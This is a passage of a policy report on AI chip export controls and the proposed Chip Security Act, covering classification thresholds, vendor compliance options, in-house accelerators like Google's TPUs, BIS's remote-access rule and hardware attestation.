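The commercial argument is harder to judge because neither side has much evidence about what buyers would do. CSIS warned that foreign customers might see American chips as instruments of US regulation and turn to other suppliers. It cited Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which had cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter jet, partly over fears of US control through its software. However, buyers placing large orders for advanced accelerators still have few suppliers to choose from. Supporters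 expect the opposite, that American exports will grow, because a government that can detect smuggling can allow more of them. The June text requires Commerce to recommend any suitable relaxation of export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but does not promise one. The amendment also includes a waiver in case foreign competition becomes a serious problem.

### Whether vendors could pick the weakest option

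The June text places the same main duty on every vendor that exports data-centre accelerators. The duty does not apply to chips inside the United States, so it would not cover Google's domestic TPUs. That matters little for a rule against smuggling, but it makes the act unsuitable for enforcing a limit on training runs.

The same duty could still lead to unequal checks, because the word "or" joins the four options and any one of them is enough. Rehman reads the text as leaving the choice to Commerce, which seems right. But Commerce could let each exporter choose, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund implies something similar when it promises "multiple compliance paths".

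If exporters could choose, each would probably take the option it found least burdensome. Google and Amazon could sign statements about the chips in their own overseas data centres. AMD could pay for audits instead of writing timing firmware. Nvidia might offer Fleet Intelligence together with the site visits it already makes. Fleet Intelligence alone should not qualify as the timing option because, according to Nvidia's manuals, the location it displays is a name that the customer supplies. Nvidia would have to persuade Commerce that the tool gives "significant confidence" in some other way, or count it as part of an inventory.

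Audits are the most obvious loophole, because the June text sets no interval for them and does not require surprise visits. Rehman objects that owners can move incriminating objects before a scheduled inspection. They can also move chips afterwards, as the smuggler with 2,400 chips in Malaysia did. If auditors came every January, they would not notice for 11 months that chips had been shipped out in February.

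An audit can also miss chips if it checks only a sample. If a fraction $f$ of a large site's chips is missing and an inspector checks $n$ serial numbers at random, the chance of finding nothing wrong is about

$$(1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of the chips were missing, an inspector who checked 100 serial numbers would fail to detect the diversion 37% of the time. Checking about 460 would reduce that to 1%. Both visits would count as "periodic on-site audits" under the June text.

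If AMD's customers faced one announced visit a year while Nvidia's faced daily timing checks, the act would push smugglers towards AMD and penalise Nvidia for having the stronger system.

The June text allows mechanisms to vary "by geographical region and by party". Some variation is sensible, because timing works much better in Kuala Lumpur than in Hanoi and a new trading company deserves closer attention than an established university. But "party" could also mean a vendor, which would let Commerce give one vendor an easier rule than a competitor selling to the same buyer in the same country. Commerce could avoid this by varying the rule only with the buyer's risk and location.

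Commerce could close most of these gaps without further legislation. It could define "reliable verification" as a maximum error rate and a maximum time to detection, and apply both to every option. It could also require audits at short notice, make timing the default for chips that support it, and require a written reason for using anything else. A court challenge like the television makers' over the word "adequate" would be harder here, because an existing provision shields export-control rules from most ordinary judicial review, and the June text extends it to the act.

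But the amendment does not require Commerce to do any of this. The final rule can go only as far as the department's recommendations allow, and it must rely on techniques that were feasible when the act became law. The report due after 210 days would therefore largely determine how strict the rule could be, and vendors that want a lenient rule would have until then to argue for it.

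## Deciding which chips the rule covers

The definition of a covered chip decides which vendors have to comply. The American definition depends mainly on speed and covers current data-centre accelerators from every large vendor, including Google, Amazon and Cerebras. Its main gaps are chips that vendors design to stay just below the speed threshold, and chips for inference (running a finished model), where memory often matters more than speed.

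### The tests in 3A090

US export rules sort products into numbered classes. Advanced AI chips belong to Export Control Classification Number 3A090, whose full text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The class uses two measures. One is total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

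An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its performance density is about 19.

If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The speed is the theoretical maximum that the manufacturer claims for dense calculations. Many data sheets also list a higher "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip multiplications by zero, but that speed doesn't count under the rule.

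| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

BIS controls chips in paragraph .a more strictly than those in .b. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is outside both paragraphs unless its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The word "designed" matters for in-house accelerators such as TPUs, which Google designs for data centres even when it has no plans to sell them.

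### How the thresholds changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first AI chip thresholds on 7 October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. They covered a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992, met both conditions. About a month later Nvidia announced the A800, which was just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s, and sold it legally in China.

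A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the condition on links and added the density tests in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also added ".z" paragraphs to nine other classes. These cover products that contain a 3A090-level chip but fall into those classes for another reason, such as a server with strong encryption. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to 3A090 as paragraph .c.

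The next change made exports easier. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 in China and AMD its MI325X, according to JD Supra. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the technical limits. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse applications to export these chips to China, but it would now consider them case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read from its memory) below 6,500 GB/s.

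Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists a TPP of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,800 for the MI325X, and the MI325X figure is within 1% of the limit. BIS seems to have chosen the products before it set the numbers. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) also describes the rule as "relatively narrowly tailored" to those two chips.

### Which vendors' chips the tests cover

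The table applies the 3A090 tests to the vendors' published speeds.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second × bits | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,800 | 19 | .a, on TPP alone |
| AMD MI350X | 9,200 × 6 | about 55,000 | not needed | .a, on TPP alone |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 × 8 | 36,900 | not needed | .a, on TPP alone |
| Google TPU v5e | 394 × 8 | 3,150 | at least 3.7 | .a or .b, on TPP and density |
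| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 × 16 | 10,700 | not needed | .a, on TPP alone |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | about 1,800 × 16 | about 29,000 | not needed | .a, on TPP alone |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | perhaps 12,500 × 16 | perhaps 200,000 | about 4 | .a, on TPP alone |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | 512 × 8 | 4,100 | 6.3 | .a, on TPP and density |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,370 | 2.9 | not covered |

The Cerebras row is a rough estimate. The company advertises 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure appears to rely on sparsity, so the dense speed in the table is a guess, set at a tenth of the advertised one. The guess hardly affects the result, because the wafer would fall below 4,800 only if its dense speed were less than 0.3% of the advertised speed.

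Google does not appear to publish the v5e's die area. Even if the die were about 858 mm², the largest a chip factory can normally print in one piece, the chip's performance density would be 3.7, enough for paragraph .b. If the die is smaller than about 530 mm², the v5e belongs in .a.

The RNGD, an inference chip from the South Korean startup FuriosaAI, is in paragraph .a only because of its density. A die 6% larger would have put it in .b. (Whether American law reaches a Korean company's chip is a separate question.)

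So 3A090 does not favour Nvidia's competitors. If a government required a governance feature on this class of chips, every large vendor would have to include it in any current data-centre accelerator it exported. A higher threshold would exempt some of these chips. At 21,000, for example, the rule would not cover the H100, the H200 or Trainium2.

TPP can also rank vendors' chips oddly. Most chips run 16-bit operations at half the speed of 8-bit ones, but Gaudi 3 runs both at about the same speed. It is slightly slower than an H200 at 8 bits, yet its TPP is nearly twice as high. An application to sell the H200 in China could therefore get case-by-case review, while one for Gaudi 3 would face a presumption of denial.

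### The definition in the Chip Security Act

In the June text of the Chip Security Act, Huizenga defines a covered product as one classified under BIS's 3A090, 4A090 (computers containing 3A090 chips), 5A002.z (encryption products containing those chips) or the related .z classes. The definition also includes "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items".

That last phrase is broader than its predecessor. The 2025 bill, in AGORA's copy, covered products under classification numbers that were successors or "substantially similar" to the listed ones. The June text applies the comparison to the product itself. Commerce could use it to cover a chip like the H20, which is outside 3A090 but can be used for much of the same work. The drawback is that a vendor can't be sure whether Commerce will find its chip "functionally equivalent", whereas it can calculate TPP from a data sheet.

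The June text excludes three groups of products:

- microprocessors such as CPUs, unless they are GPUs or something similar;
- network switch chips whose dominant function is routing traffic;
- chips, and products containing them, that nobody designed or marketed for data centres, which leaves out gaming GPUs even when their TPP is above 4,800.

The exclusion for products outside data centres may be too wide. Nvidia's DGX Station is a desk-side computer with a data-centre-class Blackwell processor. Read literally, the text would exempt the machine because Nvidia markets it for offices, but a smuggler could buy a few hundred and install them in a data centre. Commerce could try to prevent this by considering what the chip inside was designed for.

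The definition may also cover too much. The June text lists 3A090 without excluding 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory. A stack of memory on its way to a packaging plant has no processor that could respond to a landmark server. Commerce could satisfy the act with an inventory or argue that loose memory is not a data-centre product. The final law could avoid the problem by excluding 3A090.c, as BIS did in its November 2026 rule on remote access. That rule applies to 3A090 items "other than 3A090.c", according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

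The June text also directs Commerce to revise the definition "routinely", but only so that it stays limited to data-centre products. Commerce can use this power to narrow the definition, but to widen it, Commerce would have to rely on the phrase "functionally equivalent" or change 3A090 itself.

### Designing a chip to sit below the line

The H20 shows how a vendor can design a chip to fall just below a rule's thresholds. Nvidia took the H100's design and disabled most of its arithmetic units, which reduced total processing performance (TPP) to about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold. The disabled units still count towards the die area, so performance density fell to 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold.

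The density tests make some kinds of evasion expensive. A chip with a TPP of 4,799 falls outside the rule only if its density is below 1.6, which requires about 3,000 mm² of silicon. Its designer would need four H100-sized dies in one package to get 30% of one H100's TPP.

A vendor can avoid the rule more cheaply by making smaller chips. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,599 is outside 3A090 whatever its density. At the H100's density, its die would measure about 82 mm², small enough to manufacture with few defects. Ten such chips would match one H100's TPP. A server full of them would also fall outside the .z classes, which cover only products containing a chip that meets the 3A090 limits.

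Splitting the work among ten times as many chips is harder and more expensive, because the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results during training and need more boards, cables and power. This makes a limit on training harder to evade than a limit on inference, which can often run on a few chips at a time. A state or a large company could still overcome these obstacles. On the earlier assumptions, a 90-day training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 1.1 million H20s, compared with 160,000 H100s.

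These gaps matter less for an anti-smuggling rule. A smuggler has little reason to hide a chip that anyone can export legally, and a buyer who settles for slower chips already has some of the disadvantage that export controls are meant to impose.

### Memory-heavy chips for inference

To produce each token (a word or part of a word) for one user, a chip has to read all the model parameters it is using from memory. This sets an upper limit on its speed:

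$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{size of the parameters in memory}}$$

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes, and a chip serving one user must read all of it to generate each token. The H100 can read 3,350 GB/s and the H20 4,000 GB/s, so the H100 could produce at most 48 tokens a second and the H20 at most 57. The H20 is faster on this task even though it has only 15% of the H100's TPP. The H100 is faster when serving many users together, because it can then use each parameter it reads for several users, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

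TPP therefore understates what the H20 can do. Congress first tried to fix this in the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Its thresholds included memory bandwidth, which brought in the H20, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. That act did not become law, but the AI Overwatch Act revives the idea. The version offered in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) on 27 June combines TPP and density thresholds like those in 3A090 with three alternatives:

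- DRAM bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s, DRAM being the type of memory that includes HBM;
- interconnect bandwidth, the speed of a chip's links to other chips, of at least 1,100 GB/s;
- a combined total of at least 1,700 GB/s.

Meeting any one of these tests is enough, and the H20 has almost three times the required memory bandwidth. But the memory test applies only to DRAM. Cerebras keeps model parameters in SRAM, a faster type of memory on the processor itself. Its wafer-sized chip far exceeds the TPP threshold, but a smaller chip that also keeps parameters in SRAM could be fast at inference and still meet neither the TPP nor the DRAM test. A definition aimed at inference would need to count all the memory from which a chip reads parameters.

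### Thresholds that age

In 2022, a TPP threshold of 4,800 was just below the TPP of the A100, a leading chip from 2020. AMD's MI350X now has more than eleven times the threshold. As ordinary products pass a fixed threshold, a rule written for a few exceptional chips gradually comes to cover nearly all accelerators. This is mostly an advantage for a governance feature, though it also brings more small vendors and low-priced chips under the rule.

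Raising the threshold to keep up with the best chips would reduce that burden, but the older chips would remain as useful as before. Fifty thousand H100s can do as much training in 2027 as in 2023, and more efficient training methods might let them produce a better model. The case for raising the threshold is stronger when the aim is to preserve a lead over a rival, because then relative speed matters. Preserving a lead was BIS's stated purpose for the January 2026 rule.

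Vendors can also respond faster than legislators. Nvidia needed about a month to announce the A800. The AI Overwatch Act writes its thresholds into the statute, and in the Senate's version, reproduced in Punchbowl News' *AI Overwatch Final Bill Text*, Commerce could not change them until 24 months after sending Congress a strategy for AI. The Chip Security Act is more flexible because it refers to BIS's classes, which BIS can revise without Congress.

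### Thresholds, named products and total compute

A list of named products is the simplest alternative to a threshold. Nobody has to work out TPP or argue about die area, and a vendor cannot escape the rule by disabling a few circuits in a chip already on the list. But the vendor can release a new model under a new name, which stays outside the rule until officials add it. A list is also likely to miss chips from startups that officials have not heard of.

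The January 2026 rule combines the two approaches. Its thresholds apply only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a vendor gains nothing by designing a new chip with a TPP of 20,999. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' speed and memory, because TPP otherwise depends on the manufacturer's own claims.

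A governance regime could instead cover every data-centre accelerator above a low threshold by default, with Commerce publishing a list of slower chips that are also covered because it considers them functionally equivalent. Few companies design these chips, so keeping the list current would be manageable. The list would also remove much of the uncertainty in the Chip Security Act's wording.

Limits on total compute deal better with small chips, because ten chips with a TPP of 1,600 count as much as one with 16,000. BIS has tried several versions:

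| Rule | Limit |
|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | about 790 million TPP for most countries over 2025–27, roughly 50,000 H100s |
| Case-by-case rule, January 2026 | for each product, total TPP sent to China at most half of that shipped to US customers |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | a licence if a data centre gives a company from China or another restricted country more than 12 million TPP |

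*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reported that BIS never enforced the country limits and rescinded them in November 2026. The limit in the January 2026 rule rises whenever American customers buy more of the same chip.

The remote-access rule's limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 325 of Google's TPU v7s. Over 90 days, those chips would supply about half a percent of the computation used for Grok 4. A company could rent just under the limit in each of 200 data centres, but it would have to connect them to train one large model. Sites that share resources or balance workloads count together, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This makes the limit fairly hard to evade by splitting a training run, if BIS can find out which sites are connected. The limit is easier to evade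 for inference, because separate sites can each serve their own users.

The remote-access rule also has the same gap as 3A090. Its licence requirement applies only to chips in that class and related ones, so a data centre containing only H20s would not need a licence under it. A total closes the small-chip gap only if it counts every accelerator, including those too slow to be covered individually.

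A vendor has to build in a governance feature, such as a signing key, before it sells a chip, when nobody knows whether the chip will be used alone in a university laboratory or alongside 100,000 others. The duty to include the feature therefore has to depend on the individual chip rather than on total computing power, and the threshold should be low. Duties on chip operators, such as reporting a large cluster or getting a licence for a large training run, can depend on the total.

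## Handling accelerators that their makers never sell

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta still keep most of the accelerators they design, but Google began delivering TPUs to customers' own data centres in 2026. While a chip stays in its designer's building, a rule against smuggling can be enforced with few features in the chip itself. A limit on training runs is much harder to enforce there, because the company that might break the limit also holds the keys that would sign the chip's records. Checks on the building, its power supply and its network are probably more useful for enforcing that limit than a feature in the chip.

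### How many chips still stay with their designers

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would consider selling TPUs, which it had previously only rented out, to AI laboratories, financial firms and users of high-performance computing. In July, the chief financial officer of its parent company, Alphabet, said, "we delivered to customer data centers for the first time in Q2", according to Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. She did not name the customers. Revenue from these orders was small, but she expected more in 2027.

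By September, Google had three ways to make money from TPUs, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). It rents them out in its cloud, sells them directly for customers' data centres (as it does to Anthropic) and sells them through a joint venture with the investment company Blackstone. Google keeps the chips only when it rents them out. GoogleWatchBlog's *Googles KI-Power* (2026) reported that the Blackstone plan was for $25 billion of data centres that would use only TPUs, and that Meta also planned to install TPUs in its own buildings.

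The best available figures are forecasts. In August, Morgan Stanley predicted how many gigawatts of TPUs Google would sell, according to ServerNews. The table converts the gigawatts into chips on the rough assumption that each TPU v7 needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking.

| Period | Forecast sales | TPU v7s | Capacity (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 0.3 GW | about 200,000 | about 0.5 |
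| 2027 | 3.2 GW | about 2.1 million | about 4.9 |
| 2028 | 4.2 GW | about 2.8 million | about 6.4 |

Broadcom shipped TPUs totalling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so forecast sales for the second half of the year are probably around a tenth of Google's new supply. That fits Network World's report that Google keeps the bulk of its TPUs. But if the forecast for 2027 is right, Google will sell more TPU capacity that year than it had in total at the end of 2025, so a regime that exempted TPUs as in-house chips would soon be out of date.

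There is less evidence about the other designers. Analysts cited by ServerNews put Amazon ahead of Microsoft in selling AI chips to outside customers, but they may be counting rentals as sales. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips in data centres that Amazon runs. There is no public sign that Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA chips have left their designers' control. OpenAI relies mostly on other companies' data centres, so its own chip could start out in one of them.

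### Custody as a defence against smuggling

A company that keeps its chips in its own guarded buildings already has most of the information that location verification would provide. Alphabet's reported tracking of its TPUs, for example, could rely on an inventory database and the company's network records, without any special function in the chip. Such a company also has a strong reason to protect its chips, since it would lose expensive hardware and trade secrets in a theft.

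Stolen TPUs have also been hard to use, because they depend on Google's software and on direct links to one another. This protection is weakening as Google seeks outside customers. In October 2026 it released TorchTPU, free software that lets developers use TPUs to run programs written for PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, without rewriting them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Expands AI Hardware Push With 2 New TPU Chips*.

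Custody is most likely to fail when chips leave the racks. If 2% of a million chips broke down each year, 20,000 would go to repair or scrap, and a dishonest employee could mark working chips as broken. An inventory that counted only installed chips would miss them.

### The attestation route and the domestic exemption

The June text of the Chip Security Act would let some companies rely on custody of their chips by periodically stating that all of them are accounted for. Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce would first have to determine that the American company or its subsidiaries "verifiably certifies" that they keep "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of the chips. The certification would also have to cover the chips' operation, repair and disposal.

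This option depends on who operates a chip, not who designed it. Microsoft could use it for Nvidia GPUs in an Irish data centre as well as for its own Maia chips. A European cloud company with the same GPUs would need Commerce to declare the company reliable, or else use audits or timing. The option favours large American cloud companies over smaller foreign competitors, whatever chips they use.

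The wording leaves two gaps. The condition about secure control mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries, so a reliable foreign company might be able to sign only for chips that an American company controls, or it might face no control condition at all. The certification also covers repairs only "to the extent" that the American company performs or directly supervises them. A company that sent broken boards to an outside workshop could argue that it did not have to vouch for the work done there. Commerce could close this second gap by requiring a serial number for every chip that leaves a rack, and proof that the chip was returned or destroyed.

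The amendment also doesn't say how often companies must make these statements, and it doesn't require an outside auditor to check them. It does allow Commerce to verify the ownership and location of any exported chip in whatever way the department considers appropriate. A few surprise visits a year, with a count of serial numbers, would make a false statement much riskier.

The act would not apply inside the United States, so a TPU in Iowa would need no security mechanism. But Google exports a TPU when it ships one to its own data centre in Finland, so the act would cover some chips that Google never sells.

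In a rule against smuggling, the exemption is reasonable for chips that the designer keeps. It is riskier for chips that an American reseller sells to a stranger, who could ship them abroad without telling anyone.

### When the owner is the party to be checked

Keeping accelerators in their maker's custody does not prove that the maker is complying with a limit on training runs. Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 could have supported about 25 runs of Grok 4's size, and housing them in secure buildings would not have made any of those runs less likely.

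A meter in the chip is less useful when the company that owns the chip also designed it. To falsify the meter on an Nvidia GPU, Amazon would need to break it or persuade Nvidia to help. Google designs the TPU, writes its firmware and controls the signing keys. It could release firmware that counted only half the operations, and the chip would correctly attest that it was running Google's approved firmware. The regulator would need evidence that Google doesn't control, such as an independent review of the firmware or a sealed device on the power supply.

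Google's own reports would still have some value to the American government. A false report could expose executives to prosecution, and a large hidden training run would involve many engineers, any of whom might talk. Those deterrents mostly disappear in an agreement between states, because a government could order its companies to lie and punish anyone who disclosed it. Washington would not accept Huawei's word about Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre, and Beijing has no better reason to accept Google's. Each side would need its own inspectors on the other's sites, or measuring equipment that both sides had examined.

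### Checking the building instead of the chip

A site audit can establish how many accelerators a company has, whoever designed them. In 2024 BIS created an authorisation that let approved data centres abroad import advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. Applicants had to submit a customer list and a cybersecurity plan, according to Capacity's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?*. Once approved, they had to monitor the site around the clock, report periodically to BIS and accept inspections. BIS removed the authorisation in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It is still a useful model for governing in-house chips, though it covered exports and did not limit training.

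Power use sets a ceiling on how much computation a site can do. Let $P$ be the site's power supply, $p$ the power needed per chip and $h$ the capacity of each chip in H100e. On the earlier assumption that one H100e contributes about $3.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations to a 90-day run, the most the site could do in that time is

$$C = \frac{P}{p} \times h \times 3.1 \times 10^{21}.$$

For a 100-megawatt site full of TPU v7s, with $p$ at 1.5 kilowatts and $h$ at 2.3, this gives about $4.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations, just below Grok 4's total. A regulator looking for 90-day runs of that size could therefore give low priority to smaller sites, unless fast links joined them to others. The power cutoff would have to fall as chips became more efficient, and inspectors would have to count power from on-site generators as well as from the grid.

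Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If the final rule names only GPUs, a company could import TPUs without disclosing them, but the power they use would still count towards the total it reports.

Power use reveals much less about what the chips are doing, because a large site may use as much electricity answering users' questions as it would training a model. Network traffic is a better clue, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. In a TPU pod, much of this traffic travels over direct links that bypass ordinary network equipment. But a full TPU v7 pod has only about 21,000 H100e of capacity and would need nearly two years to complete a training run of Grok 4's size. Finishing in 90 days would take about eight pods, and an inspector could measure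 the traffic between them.

A company could try to disguise the pattern of power use and network traffic that training produces. Some training methods exchange data less often. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the best ones, so much of the work resembles serving users. An inspector might therefore mistake a training run for ordinary use. Inspectors would do best to use power and traffic measurements to choose which sites to question, then settle doubtful cases with software records and interviews.

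Requiring companies to report large training runs would let inspectors compare the reports with those measurements. If Google reported no run above $10^{26}$ operations while eight of its pods exchanged data heavily for three months, it would have to explain the discrepancy. Without measurements, the reports would mainly bind companies that intended to comply anyway.

### Customer checks and the remote-access rule

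An owner can also rent its chips to someone who could not legally buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026, covers such rentals by data centres abroad. It sets a licence threshold of 12 million TPP on computing power for companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including whether anyone in those countries indirectly owns them.

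The rule suits in-house accelerators because it does not depend on a sale. It applies to anyone who possesses the chips, even if they had no part in the original export, according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026). If the operator starts using the chips for a restricted customer, BIS treats the change as a transfer even though the chips have not moved. The licence requirement has no general exemption for American operators, so it would apply to a Google data centre in Singapore.

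Companies cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions. Katten explains that a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customers. The rule also covers a customer in an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company. Operators may therefore need to know their customers' customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. Data centres that already served restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

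The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or content to show to users. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exception excludes systems that incorporate generative models. An operator would still have trouble telling from outside whether a customer used rented chips only for recommendations.

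The rule's legal basis is less secure than that of ordinary export controls. BIS previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider did not send the user any hardware, software or technology. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the rule appears to expand BIS's authority. This resembles the broadcast flag case, in which the FCC claimed a power it had earlier told Congress it lacked.

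BIS has a reasonable reply, though. Since October 2023 its rules have restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries "for" a company headquartered in China, and BIS now maintains that this always included chips whose computing power the company rented. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) questions this because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention such rentals. The new rule also applies the licence requirement to hardware transfers, which BIS clearly can control. The rule would be most vulnerable where a new customer logs in but no hardware is transferred.

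Even if courts uphold the rule, it does not limit training. An American or Japanese company could rent any number of TPUs without reporting what it trained. The rule also covers only chips abroad, so it does not regulate a Chinese company's use of TPUs in Iowa.

### One cluster in three hands

Suppose Google installs a full pod of 9,216 TPU v7s at its own site in Iowa. It later moves the pod to a hall it leases in Johor, Malaysia, and then sells it there to a Malaysian cloud company. The pod has about 340 million TPP, 28 times the remote-access limit. The table assumes that the June text has become law and that Commerce's final rule offers all its options.

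| | Google's site in Iowa | Google's leased hall in Johor | Johor, after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for Malaysia | not needed | not needed, but monthly reports | needed for the transfer |
| Remote-access licence | not needed | needed above 12 million TPP for restricted companies | the same limit, but the buyer must comply |
| Chip Security Act | exempt | Google can certify control | audits, timing or a statement if Commerce considers the buyer reliable |
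| Limit or report on training | none under these rules | none under these rules | none under these rules |

While the pod is in Iowa, neither the act nor the remote-access rule imposes a duty, even if Google uses it to train a very large model. Moving the pod to Johor, Malaysia, is an export. The November rule added a licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for recipients or users with an American parent company. Google would therefore not need that licence, but it would have to report. It could rent up to about 3.5% of the pod to restricted companies before it needed a remote-access licence.

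The lease makes Google's certification under the act harder. If the landlord's technicians could enter the hall and replace boards unsupervised, Google might not be able to certify continuous control. It could avoid this with a lease that lets only its own staff handle the TPUs. The landlord has some exposure too. *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (Robson, 2025) warns that US controls apply to the hardware "in perpetuity", so even a company that only hosts a tenant's servers should know what they contain and who uses them.

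The sale changes the duties even though the pod does not move, because a change of user within a country counts as a transfer. The buyer has no American parent, so the transfer needs a licence. BIS would decide case by case, considering how well Malaysia enforces export controls and cooperates with the United States. Google would no longer control the pod and could no longer certify it. The buyer would need audits, timing checks or Commerce's agreement that it was reliable enough to make its own statements. If the buyer were Meta, it could take over with its own certification and would need no Malaysian licence.

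The duties also depend on the country. According to the National Law Review, when a sale needs no licence, the seller must tell the buyer that a later switch to restricted customers will require BIS's permission. If the Malaysian company later asked to ship the pod to Shanghai, BIS would review the request with a presumption of denial, because each TPU's TPP of 36,900 is above the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review. If the company shipped it without asking, a location check could reveal the diversion.

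That check works only if Google built a signing key into the TPU long before the sale. A rule could therefore require the key even in accelerators that the designer plans to keep, and require location checks only once they leave the designer's control. Google may already have much of what it needs, because its TPU 8tx, a system for government and regulated customers, pairs existing TPU 8t chips with AMD processors and uses hardware-level security to protect data during processing. Such systems usually rely on attestation, though a regulator would still have to find out whether the signing key identifies each TPU or only the AMD processor beside it.

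## Giving all vendors a common root of trust

A regulator could check every vendor's chips with the same software if all of them proved their identity in the same way. A chip does this with its root of trust, which holds the identity keys and starts the chain of checks on everything loaded later. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have designed a shared one, Caliptra, and published it for anyone to use. With Caliptra, a regulator could identify which chip is replying and which firmware it is running. Caliptra would not measure distance, enforce a licence or count operations, and its designers did not try to protect it against an owner who opens the chip's package.

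### What accelerators offer now

Nvidia's H100 checks its firmware's signature at start-up. It also offers confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data from the company operating the machine. In that mode an H100 can sign a report about itself, even though Nvidia's monitoring service attests only newer chips. As of April 2025, according to Petrie and colleagues, confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread across several GPUs, which excluded large training runs. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support such jobs.

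AMD lists secure boot, secure updates and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation" for its MI350 series. DICE is an industry standard for deriving a device's keys in layers. For confidential computing on the MI350P, AMD tells customers to pair the GPU with one of its EPYC server processors. This setup encrypts memory on the processor's side, so data may be less well protected once it reaches the GPU. For the MI455X, AMD advertises attestation by each device and encryption of memory and the links between chips. These are marketing claims, and a regulator would need the technical manuals to judge them.

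| Accelerator | Checks firmware at start-up | Signs a report about itself | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, Blackwell | yes | yes | yes |
| AMD MI350 series | yes | yes | MI350P, with an AMD server processor |
| AMD MI455X | probably | yes | encrypted memory and links |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Google TPU 8tx | unclear | unclear for each TPU | yes |
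| Amazon Trainium | unclear | unclear for each chip | unclear |
| Cerebras WSE-3, FuriosaAI RNGD | unclear | unclear | unclear |

CNAS found many of the necessary security functions in Intel's chips, but that doesn't show which of them Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator has. Google and Amazon put much of their security in the host computer, using a security chip called Titan at Google and a set of security components called Nitro at Amazon. A host that can prove its own identity may still be unable to detect that someone has replaced the accelerator plugged into it, so a regulator would have to ask both companies whether each accelerator has its own key.

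Two vendors can also follow the same standard but produce reports that need different software to read. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* explains that the DICE specification intentionally leaves many details to the implementer, including exactly what goes into each key. A regulator checking five vendors might therefore need five verification programs.

### How Caliptra starts a chip

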